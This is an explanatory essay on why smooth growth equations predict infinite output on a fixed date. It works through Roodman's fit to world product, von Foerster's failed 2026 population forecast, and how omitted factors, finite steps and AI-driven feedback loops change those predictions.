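# Where smooth models of economic growth break down: the factors they leave out at extreme growth rates

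## How a growth model reaches infinity on a fixed date

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. The usual measure for the whole world is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced in a year. A growth model is a set of equations that links output to inputs such as workers, machines and knowledge, and describes how those inputs change. Economists use growth models to explain why growth was faster in some eras than in others, and to project growth decades ahead.

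When researchers fit some of these models to the long record of human history and run them forward, output becomes infinite on a particular date, often within this century. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, but the same equations trace twelve thousand years of growth fairly well and are closely related to the models in economics textbooks. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) therefore kept the equations and read the infinity as a sign that they lose accuracy outside a certain range, where some factor they leave out begins to matter.

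### Growth rates and smooth time

A growth rate is the increase in output over a period, divided by output at the start. GWP rose from $71.6 trillion in 2018 to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), a rate of 2.9%. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential: at 3% a year an economy doubles about every 23 years, whether it starts small or large. In symbols,

ẏ = sy

where y is output, s is the growth rate and ẏ ("y-dot") is the derivative of y, the speed at which y is changing at a given instant.

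The derivative is the change in y over an interval, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks to zero. A model that uses it, called a smooth model, therefore assumes that growth happens in infinitely many infinitely small steps, and that the gains from each step start producing further gains immediately. At familiar growth rates, this assumption is harmless. An economy that adds 3% once a year ends the year at 1.0300 times its starting size, and one that adds it continuously ends at 1.0305. At 100% a year, the two figures are 2 and 2.72, and the gap widens at higher rates.

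Now let the growth rate itself rise with the size of the economy:

ẏ = sy^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is sy^B. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is 0, the growth is exponential again. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and if B is 0.5, it grows about 41% faster. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising.

A change of variable solves the equation. Let x = y^(−B), a quantity that gets smaller as output gets larger. By the chain rule its derivative is −By^(−B−1)ẏ, and putting in the expression for ẏ leaves

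ẋ = −sB

Everything involving y has cancelled. So x falls at a constant speed, like the level in a tank that drains steadily, and it hits zero after a time equal to its starting value divided by that speed. When x is zero, y is infinite. The date is

t* = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

with y₀ the starting output and t* counted from the start. The path of output on the way there is y = (sB(t* − t))^(−1/B), which is hyperbolic growth.

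In this formula, sy₀^B is the current growth rate, so the time left equals 1 divided by the product of B and that rate. It follows that each doubling uses up the same fraction of the remaining time, which is how infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. When B equals 1, that fraction is a half, so the doublings take a half, a quarter, an eighth of the total and so on, which add up to t*.

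Accelerating growth does not always reach infinity on a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) for any equation of the form ẏ = f(y). Climbing a small distance dy takes time dy/f(y), and there is a singularity if and only if these times add up to a finite total as y goes to infinity. For f(y) = y log(y), the total is infinite. Growth is then doubly exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, but y stays finite on every date. For a power of y with any exponent above 1, the total is finite and there is a singularity. The power law that economists usually write down therefore partly accounts for the singularity, since it cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a fixed date.

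### Production, reinvestment and Solow's steady state

The scale effect has to come from somewhere, and in economics it comes from the production function, the rule that turns inputs into output. The most common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour and A is technology, meaning know-how. The exponent α measures how much capital contributes. With α at 0.3, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%, because each worker has more machines to look after. This effect is called diminishing returns to capital. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, because one could build and staff a second copy of every factory.

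The other half of a growth model describes how inputs accumulate. People consume most of output and invest the rest, while old equipment wears out:

K̇ = iY − δK

where i is the share of output invested and δ is the rate of depreciation. Output builds capital, and capital raises output. This is a feedback loop, but with diminishing returns it is a weak one.

Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out how such a loop behaves when the labour force grows at a given constant rate n. With no depreciation and technology fixed at 1, capital grows at the rate i(L/K)^(1−α). This rate falls when capital grows faster than labour, because L/K falls, and rises when capital grows more slowly. Capital, labour and output therefore all end up growing at rate n. Improving technology adds further growth. A country that invests more becomes richer, but its growth rate rises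 only temporarily.

Capital is endogenous in this model, which means the model explains its growth, but labour and technology are exogenous, so the modeller sets their growth rates. Almost four decades later, Solow (1994) wrote in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* that no one could have meant to deny that the economy partly drives technical progress, and that the difficulty was finding something useful to say about how. Still, the model's steady growth rate is determined by the rates the modeller chose.

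In the same article, Solow criticised a family of newer models that needed exactly constant returns to capital, and asked what would happen if the returns increased slightly. If output is K^1.05, 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a difference that statisticians might never detect. Yet a country that invests a tenth of its output, and starts with capital worth one year's output, would reach infinite output in about 200 years. In a well-known joke, Solow remarked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas." To postpone the date for a million years, the exponent would have to exceed 1 by no more than one hundred-thousandth.

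### Making every input endogenous

Solow meant the infinity as an objection, but it is harder to dismiss when technology is part of the feedback loop, because any number of factories can use the same design, while a worker or a machine can be in only one factory at a time. The economist Paul Romer made this difference central to growth theory in 1990. Doubling the factories and the workers doubles output even with no new ideas, and doubling the stock of ideas as well raises output further, so the inputs together have increasing returns.

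Roodman demonstrates the consequence on a whiteboard. His economy has four inputs (labour, capital, human capital and technology), with one unit of each, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. In the third generation, each input rises from 6 to 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has therefore grown by a factor of 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 49 in the third.

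The numbers on the whiteboard stay finite however long one continues, but the smooth version of the same rule reaches infinity in a finite time. If x is the amount of each input, output is x², and the rule that inputs grow by the amount of output becomes ẋ = x². With s, B and the starting value all equal to 1, the blow-up formula puts the singularity at exactly one generation, when the stepwise economy has reached an output of 4.

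*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) treats the general case, in which every input follows the kind of equation Solow gave to capital, with a share of output flowing in and depreciation flowing out. Steady positive growth then becomes almost impossible. Inputs either shrink at their rates of depreciation or explode, all reaching infinity at the same moment. In one pair of simulations, labour starts at 1 in both runs, and the other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher starting values stagnates for a long time and then explodes around the year 1800, while the other never escapes poverty.

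The model can remain unstable even as ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy also has far more to spend on research. In Roodman's example, it remains unstable even if each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research spending to almost 1/512 of what it was. United States data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a cut to about an eighth, which is severe but far too small to restore stability. The exogenous inputs keep Solow's economy steady, and removing them makes it unstable.

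### Fitting the equation to twelve thousand years

Roodman shows that a model with many inputs behaves more and more like the single equation ẏ = sy^(1+B) as it nears a singularity. That gives him a reason to fit this equation directly to GWP. Others had done similar things, including Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite in November 2026.

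Roodman's preferred data series has 36 points, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion, and ends at $73,640 billion. The figures for ancient dates are little more than population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence. He gives those points about a third of the weight of modern ones.

Roodman also added a random term to allow for accidents such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, using the stochastic calculus that financial economists use to price options. The growth rate at any moment is roughly sy^B, plus a constant for depreciation, plus a random shock. Given GWP on one date, the model yields a distribution of possible values for the next. Roodman then searched for the parameter values that make the recorded series most probable, calculating the probability of each value from the one before it.

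The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the fit is clearly inconsistent with plain exponential growth. Starting from 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2073. Shifting all the historical figures up or down by their estimated margins of error moves the median only between 2043 and 2050.

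Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity a possibility rather than a certainty, but in the fitted model the chance that the world economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. This is because the random shocks in this model shrink as x, the variable from the earlier derivation, falls towards zero, so they cannot reverse its fall for long. Depreciation would outweigh growth only if GWP fell to about $70 million, roughly a millionth of its present level. The 1 in 10^69 figure makes no allowance for the equation being wrong.

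The date can be checked by hand with s = 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, B = 0.552 and y₀ = 73,640, in billions of dollars. Then y₀^(−B) is 0.00206 and sB is 0.0000811, and dividing the first by the second gives 25 years, or 2044. The random term slows the average fall of x a little, which accounts for the remaining three years. On the 25-year path, the first doubling of GWP takes eight years, the second five and a half, and the third less than four. After ten doublings, about half a year is left for all the rest.

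The date depends heavily on the starting growth rate. With these estimates, the equation implies growth of 7.1% in 2019, one of several periods that the model fits badly, when actual growth was 2.9%. Starting from the actual rate with the same B, the model reaches infinity in 62 years rather than 25. Changing the starting rate this way doesn't prevent the model from reaching infinity, because that requires only a positive B.

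The equation matters even if it stops holding well before GWP approaches infinity. Its growth rate reaches 30% a year about six years before the singularity, when GWP is about thirteen times its 2019 level. Economists who study these scenarios call growth that fast, roughly ten times the recent rate, "explosive growth".

### Why AI reopens the question

Income per person in frontier economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for well over a century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses population to explain why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Labour was accumulable, meaning that extra output produced extra labour. From about 1880, families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output no longer produced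 extra labour, and the returns to capital and technology alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating.

AI could close the loop again. If machines can do the work that people do, including research, then investment can multiply labour just as it multiplies factories. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how strong the loop would need to be. Once AI substitutes for workers, output in the paper's model depends only on technology and on a broad stock of capital that includes the machines doing the work. The exponent on this capital is β. Estimates for the United States suggest that technology grows about 0.32% for every 1% growth in research effort. If research spending keeps pace with capital, a 1% increase in capital eventually raises output by (β + 0.32)%, and growth becomes hyperbolic when β + 0.32 exceeds 1. So β only needs to exceed about 0.68.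 Copying every factory along with its machine workers would double output, which makes β equal to 1, well above that threshold.

Their other calculation does not require increasing returns. It assumes that technology stands still and that the hardware to run one digital worker, as productive as an average American, costs about $15,000. An economy that invests a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year by building digital workers and equipment for them. This growth is explosive, but it has no singularity because it is exponential. The cost figure depends on a best guess about how much computation a human brain performs, and the result would not hold if the cost were much higher. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against confidence in that number.

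More recent work finds the same structure in narrower loops. In AI research, Ord notes, the amount of AI labour is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better software therefore provides more AI labour to improve the software further, which can produce a singularity even with a fixed stock of computers, provided that progress does not get harder too quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a singularity from data and capital. Either alone gives finite growth, but each speeds the accumulation of the other, so together they drive output to infinity in finite time. Other papers focus on what could interrupt such loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible bottlenecks in human labour, computing power and data. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats artificial labour as a stock that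 someone has to pay for, and examines when the income from machines yields enough saving to build more of them.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinities to come true. A hyperbola may still describe part of the path better than an exponential does, until something else takes over. Roodman names three possible reasons for the change: the infinitely small steps of calculus, his model's fixed split of output between consumption and investment, and the physical flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

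## How a neglected factor takes over, and the case of world population

A modeller can usually leave out a factor that makes almost no difference at the sizes economies have reached so far. The omission matters if the factor's effect rises with size faster than the effects in the model do. It will then dominate sooner or later, however small it is today. The simplest way to represent such a factor is to subtract a second term from the growth equation:

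ẏ = sy^(1+B) − εy^m

The number ε (epsilon) is positive and very small, and the exponent m is larger than 1+B. The new damping term could stand for congestion, pollution or anything else that holds growth back more and more as output rises.

The two terms are equal when sy^(1+B) = εy^m. Dividing both sides by εy^(1+B) gives y^(m−1−B) = s/ε, so the size at which they balance, the crossover level, is

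y = (s/ε)^(1/(m−1−B))

Growth stops at the crossover level, y_c. A smaller economy grows towards this level and a larger one shrinks back to it, so output never becomes infinite. At any smaller size y, the damping term removes a share (y/y_c)^(m−1−B) of growth.

In the equation ẏ = y² − 10⁻⁶y³, s and B are 1, m is 3 and the crossover level is 1,000,000. When y is 1,000, the growth term y² is 1,000,000 and the damping term 10⁻⁶y³ is 1,000, so damping removes 0.1% of growth. It removes 1% when y is 10,000, 10% at 100,000 and all of it at 1,000,000.

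Someone with records only up to y = 1,000 would have almost no chance of noticing the damping. Suppose output starts at 1. Without damping, it reaches 1,000 at time 0.999 and infinity at time 1. With damping, it is 993 at time 0.999. Errors in historical estimates of output are far larger than this 0.7% gap, and a slight change in s or B would hide it anyway. The same records would fit a ceiling of a million, a ceiling of a billion or no ceiling.

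The equation that Roodman fitted to GWP could also omit a factor whose effect has so far been too small to notice. Suppose the equation had an added damping term with an exponent of 2.55, one more than his 1+B, that would stop growth when output reached a thousand times its 2019 level. In 2019, the term would have lowered the model's growth rate from 7.1% to 7.09%.

In this example, the equation without damping accurately predicts when growth will be fastest, but not how high output will go. At time 1, when its output is infinite, the economy with damping has reached an output of about 87,000. That economy's growth rate peaks about 12 millionths of a time unit later, when output is 500,000. If the unit is a thousand years, the delay is four days. Ord makes the related point that a hyperbola for AI might hold for only a short time and still describe a very large range of capabilities, because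 so much of the rise happens in that time.

A real economy faces many damping terms at once, and the one with the lowest crossover level matters most. If one factor stops growth at a million and another would stop it at a billion, the economy never gets large enough for the second to have much effect. A forecaster can therefore identify a real limit and still be wrong about what will end growth.

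A neglected factor does not have to stop growth. If the growth term is divided by 1 + (y/y_c)^B, a small economy still follows ẏ = sy^(1+B), but the growth rate of a large one levels off at s(y_c)^B, and growth becomes exponential. Other omitted terms could make growth faster. All these equations behave almost identically while the economy is small, so we cannot tell which is right from a good fit to past data.

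### Singularities as warnings

Physicists usually treat an equation that reaches infinity as a sign that the system it describes will change. Johansen and Sornette (2001) applied this reading to human history in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They fitted accelerating curves to world population, GWP and stock market indices, which pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They argued that singularities do not occur in nature, but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

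One of their analogies is the phase transition, such as the change from liquid to gas. In the theory of an infinitely large sample, some quantities become infinite at a critical point. In a real sample they peak at a high but finite value, which physicists call a finite-size effect. Another is Euler's disk, a coin spinning down on a table. It rattles faster and faster as it settles, and in the idealised equations it completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. In practice, air drag and contact with the table stop it abruptly.

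Population growth had already slowed by the time Johansen and Sornette wrote, after peaking at 2.1% a year in 1970. They treated the slowdown as the same kind of rounding. The peak came about 80 years before their critical date, only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

The analogy with the coin is weaker than it looks. Physicists can study friction separately from the spinning, and everyone knows that the coin ends up lying still. For the world economy, we can infer from the singularity only that something must intervene, which we already knew because output cannot be infinite.

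The analysis does not establish what will intervene, and its timing is imprecise. A simple curve through the population data put the critical point at 2078. Adding oscillations around the trend gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079, and the fit changed substantially when Johansen and Sornette dropped the figures after 1970. Eighty years may be short compared with two millennia, but it is long for planning. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, because continued acceleration would count as the approach to the critical point and a slowdown as the rounding.

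The direction is also open, because the same curve is compatible with each of their scenarios. These include a severe recession on a ruined planet, a smooth transition to an economy that lives within ecological limits, and a society that values knowledge above material wealth. Another is the settlement of other planets, which could start a new acceleration and lead to another singularity centuries later.

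### The forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is a rare case in which a projected singularity can be checked against events, because the projected date has passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual biological model, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. They argued that people differ from fruit flies because people communicate and can therefore form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at protecting and feeding itself, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

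They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the number of people. This is the equation ẏ = sy^(1+B) with B equal to 1/k. They then fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (t* − t)^0.99

with t* at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. The value of k was 0.99, so B was almost exactly 1. Deviations from the curve were typically about 7%. The exact day was a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

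Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve back in time. It put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. They attributed this failure to the equation's assumption that people communicate, which loses its meaning when there are very few people.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that technology would keep up with the need for food, as it had for a hundred generations. The great-great-grandchildren of people then living would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible ways to do this.

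Soon after the paper appeared, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who recalls discussing the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with unchanging rules was hopeless, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

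### How the curve failed

The formula matched world population well for about thirty years. The table compares it with the dates Johansen and Sornette give for world population reaching each billion, and with the 2023 figure in Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
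| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula began to fail in about 1993. Until then, the world had slightly more people than the formula implied. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article by Umpleby in *Science*, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

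From 1960 to 1974, population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, while the formula implied 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987, actual growth fell to 1.7%, while the rate implied by the formula rose to 2.2%. From 1987 to 1999, actual growth was 1.5% and the implied rate was 3.0%. Growth had therefore been slowing for nearly two decades when the article reported that population was ahead of schedule. A total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so a neglected factor shows up earlier in the rate.

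The forecast is wrong even allowing for its error range of five and a half years. With t* at the latest date in that range, in mid-2032, the formula gives more than 30 billion people for November 2026.

### Why births fell

The missing factor was the number of children people have. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

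A model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 makes it easier to see where this possibility enters. As Johansen and Sornette set it out, output depends on technology A and population L:

Y = (AL)^(1−α)

Here α, which lies between 0 and 1, represents the drag from a fixed supply of land. If technology stands still, more people means less output per person. Kremer assumes that more people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate cL, where c is a constant. He also assumes that population always expands until output per person falls back to subsistence level.

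Output per person is A^(1−α)L^(−α), which stays constant only if α times the growth rate of population equals (1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Technology grows at the rate cL, so the growth rate of population is ((1−α)/α)cL, which is proportional to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. It assumes that people turn every increase in output into more people, which stopped being true once richer families began to have fewer children.

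Economists have proposed several reasons for the change. Roodman describes a 1988 model by Ronald Lee in which population growth rises with income but falls as technology advances. Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 theory combines fertility, education, technology and land. In it, technical progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Adair Turner, a British economist and former financial regulator, links low fertility to prosperity and women's education in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025).

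People do not always freely choose to have fewer children. Americans still say that they want two or more on average, and *What pronatalists get wrong about population data*, in The Conversation, attributes part of the shortfall to the cost of raising children and uncertainty about the future. Some governments also restricted or discouraged births, most forcefully in China. But fertility fell in many countries without such policies. *Experts* (Nater, 2026), an article for a group that campaigns for a smaller population, reports that about two-thirds of people now live where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the rate at which each generation replaces itself.

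The global birth rate is now about half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Von Foerster and colleagues thought a central control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", would have to make this cut, but most of it happened without one. Population has kept growing because people live longer and because the large generations of earlier decades have had children.

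A damping term that depends only on the number of people does not describe this well. In the example with y² and y³, the growth rate peaks at half the crossover level. World population was between 3 and 4 billion when its growth rate peaked, which would put the ceiling below 8 billion, but more than 8 billion people are now alive. A smaller exponent on the damping term would raise the ceiling somewhat. But income, schooling and contraception changed along with population, and at different times in different countries, so a function of population alone probably can't capture their effect.

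### Rounding off the singularity

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated von Foerster's analysis with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time. On this plot, hyperbolic growth with B = 1 is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity.

From 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. Earlier growth was much slower. Yakovenko describes it with the equation

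Ṅ = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. The first term alone would give exponential growth. The second is a neglected term that speeds growth up. When the world had about 4.5 million people, around 10,000 BCE, it added only 1% to the growth rate. At 390 million people, a level that the fitted curve reaches in 1191, it doubled the rate.

If this earlier pattern had continued, the singularity would have come in 3130. But around 1700 population growth became about four times as fast, a change that Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with the same data and method would not have foreseen this change, and so would have missed the date by eleven centuries.

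This weakens the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. It also supports the economist Javier Birchenall's comment in *Science* that the failed forecast is a warning against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). Although the original curve covered two thousand years, the singularity in this century depends on the last three hundred.

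After 2000, the points on Yakovenko's plot bend away from the line. He fits the bend with a formula that physicists use for quantities that approach zero without crossing it:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + w²) / C

Long before 2030, the width w has little effect and the formula gives the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, w keeps 1/N above zero, so the population N stays finite. With w at 32 years, the formula gives a population that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

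The decline comes from the choice of formula. The square root is symmetrical around t*, so population must fall after 2030 just as it rose before. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same hyperbola by limiting the number of people added each year, which makes population level off without declining. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula because the yearly increase peaked decades before 2030. That is a fair objection, but it does not show that the symmetrical formula is right.

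His own formula also fits growth rates poorly. Its growth rate peaks at 1.6% a year in 1998, whereas the actual rate peaked at about 2.1% around 1970. It predicts an average increase of about 24 million people a year between 2023 and 2030. The actual increase in the early 2020s was roughly 70 million a year, and at that pace population would pass the predicted peak within three years.

The United Nations' 2024 projections, as Yakovenko reports them, put the peak in the mid-2080s, more than fifty years after his date. Demographers build such projections from assumptions about births and deaths in each age group and region, so the projections include the factor that von Foerster left out. Demographers still have to guess how many children people will want. The 2022 edition had population peaking in the 2080s and staying at that level until 2100, and Yakovenko thinks later editions will move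 the peak closer. His date is roughly compatible with the UN's low-fertility scenario. Even if he is right about an early peak, fertility will explain it better than the symmetry of a square root does.

### Which limit came first

Von Foerster's forecast stayed close to the true population figures for three decades. When it appeared, demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. Slashdot quotes this objection from a news article in *Science*. It also quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who wrote two years after the original paper that he expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

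The nine months of pregnancy limit how fast a population can grow, but this limit starts to matter only when the population is very large. On von Foerster's curve, the doubling time is about half the time left before the singularity, so it falls to nine months only a year and a half before the singularity, when the population is about 120 billion.

Lack of space comes later still. The 1960 paper puts the earth's land area at 52.7 million square miles, or about 136 trillion square metres. The curve reaches one person per square metre of land roughly eleven hours before the singularity. Disease or a shortage of food or water would surely have stopped the growth long before then, but the growth rate had already begun to fall when there were fewer than 4 billion people, because parents were having fewer children.

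Even after the turn, there was room for a great deal of growth, and population has more than doubled since.

If machine workers restored the feedback between output and labour, that feedback would not depend on people's wish to have children. The number of machine workers would depend on how much their owners earn from them and how much they reinvest. These are also human choices, but the history of fertility gives no reason to expect that people will want fewer machines as they grow richer.

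## Finite steps, delays and the time innovations take to spread

Machine workers, like human ones, would take time to make. Engineers have to design the chips, and builders have to finish the factory that produces them, before a digital worker can earn the money that pays for the next one. Smooth growth models leave out this delay. Roodman points out that in these models, every innovation arrives in infinitely small pieces that reach the whole world at infinite speed. This simplification is the first of his three possible reasons why the equation reaches infinity and real economies do not.

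In his technical paper, Roodman suggests that the approximation may be good enough at growth of 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. An economy growing by 1% an hour would double every three days. Parts for new factories take about two weeks to cross the Pacific by container ship, and in that time the economy would grow almost thirtyfold.

### Growing in steps

If output y follows the equation ẏ = y² and starts at 1, the smooth solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at time 1. Applying the same rule in steps of 0.1 adds 0.1 × y² at each step and holds output constant between steps. The first step takes y from 1 to 1.1, and the second adds 0.1 × 1.21, taking it to 1.221.

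| Time | Smooth growth | Steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 1.3 | no value | 58 |
| 1.4 | no value | 398 |
| 1.5 | no value | 16,250 |
| 1.6 | no value | 26 million |

Like Roodman's whiteboard economy, the stepped version never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount to a finite amount. Shorter steps keep it close to the smooth curve for longer. With steps of 0.01, y is about 30 at time 1, and by time 1.08 it has passed 20 million.

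The two versions differ most once growth within a single step is no longer small. When y is 10, one step of 0.1 doubles it. When y is far above 10, each step roughly squares y and divides the result by ten, so the number of digits almost doubles. This is doubly exponential growth, and it soon produces numbers too large for a computer's usual number format. Roodman's simulations also use steps, in one case 100 million of them, each representing ten minutes, and they end in numerical overflow rather than infinity.

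Roodman therefore concedes that this first candidate would keep GWP from becoming infinite, but that GWP could still get "stupendously big". The last step in the table multiplies output 1,600-fold in a single round of investment. No real economy could do that, so something other than the step length would have to prevent it.

### When steps can still reach infinity

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps because the sound takes time to travel between them. Ord notes that this delay is about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart. People don't hear the separate steps, so a smooth model is fine. In AI research, one cycle of feedback can take months or years, and Ord asks whether growth can still become infinite when the steps are that long.

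Smooth equations rarely produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, as ẏ = y log(y) does. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried out equations on a computer and found that a small change can make such growth infinite in finite time. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the equation ẋ = x(1 + log x), starting from x = 1, gives x = exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every time t. Squaring the factor in brackets gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.9, the first solution has reached 4.3 and the second about 8,100.

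With steps, the unusual case becomes the normal one. Write the rule as

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + f(yₙ)

where n counts the trips round the loop. For y to be infinite by some particular step, either infinitely many steps must come before it or one step must add an infinite amount. Neither can happen, however fast f grows. If f(y) is the exponential of y, the result is a tower of powers that gets one storey taller with each step, and every value in it is still finite.

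This argument is about steps, but forecasters need dates, so Ord gives each trip round the loop its own duration, Tₙ, which he calls the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and the ones it causes. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so y stays finite. But if the first takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year.

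Ord's theorem follows from this. Growth reaches infinity on a fixed date if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in y, added up over the same generations, exceed every bound.

When both conditions hold, all the steps are over by a certain date, and by then y has grown past every finite number. If the first condition fails, too few steps happen before any date for y to do this, and if the second fails, y stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many steps.

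Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, each generation multiplies y by 2^y, but the nth generation takes 1/n of a time unit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so although about 12,000 generations fit into the first 10 time units and 272 million into the first 20, infinitely many never fit into a finite time, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to y but takes 1/n^1.01 of a time unit. The additions to y have no finite total, but the times add up to about 100.6 units, so y is infinite at that time.

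If the first loop starts at 1, y is 2,048 after three generations and has 620 digits after four, at time 2.08. If the second starts at zero, y is only about 460 when one time unit remains before it becomes infinite, and about 2,500 when a billionth of a unit remains. The first loop would transform the world almost at once even though it never becomes infinite, while the second would look unremarkable until immeasurably close to its singularity. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how large an economy could become while the model still applies.

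### Machines that speed up their own improvement

The idea that generation times might shrink is older than most of the economic literature. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that if artificial researchers ever matched the whole human community of computer scientists, the number of researchers would double and the halving time would fall to two years. More researchers would follow, and the halving time would keep falling.

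His model has two equations. In the first, the research community c grows at the rate Rx, where R is spending on AI researchers and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to c. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 4.6 years at his highest level of spending, 11.1 years at a tenth of it, and 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes this time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between c and x.

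Like Roodman, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations were breaking down. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of completely new technologies.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that faster computers add knowledge faster. Moravec called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of adding to them. Under the weaker assumption that total computing power is the square of knowledge, knowledge still becomes infinite on a fixed date. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

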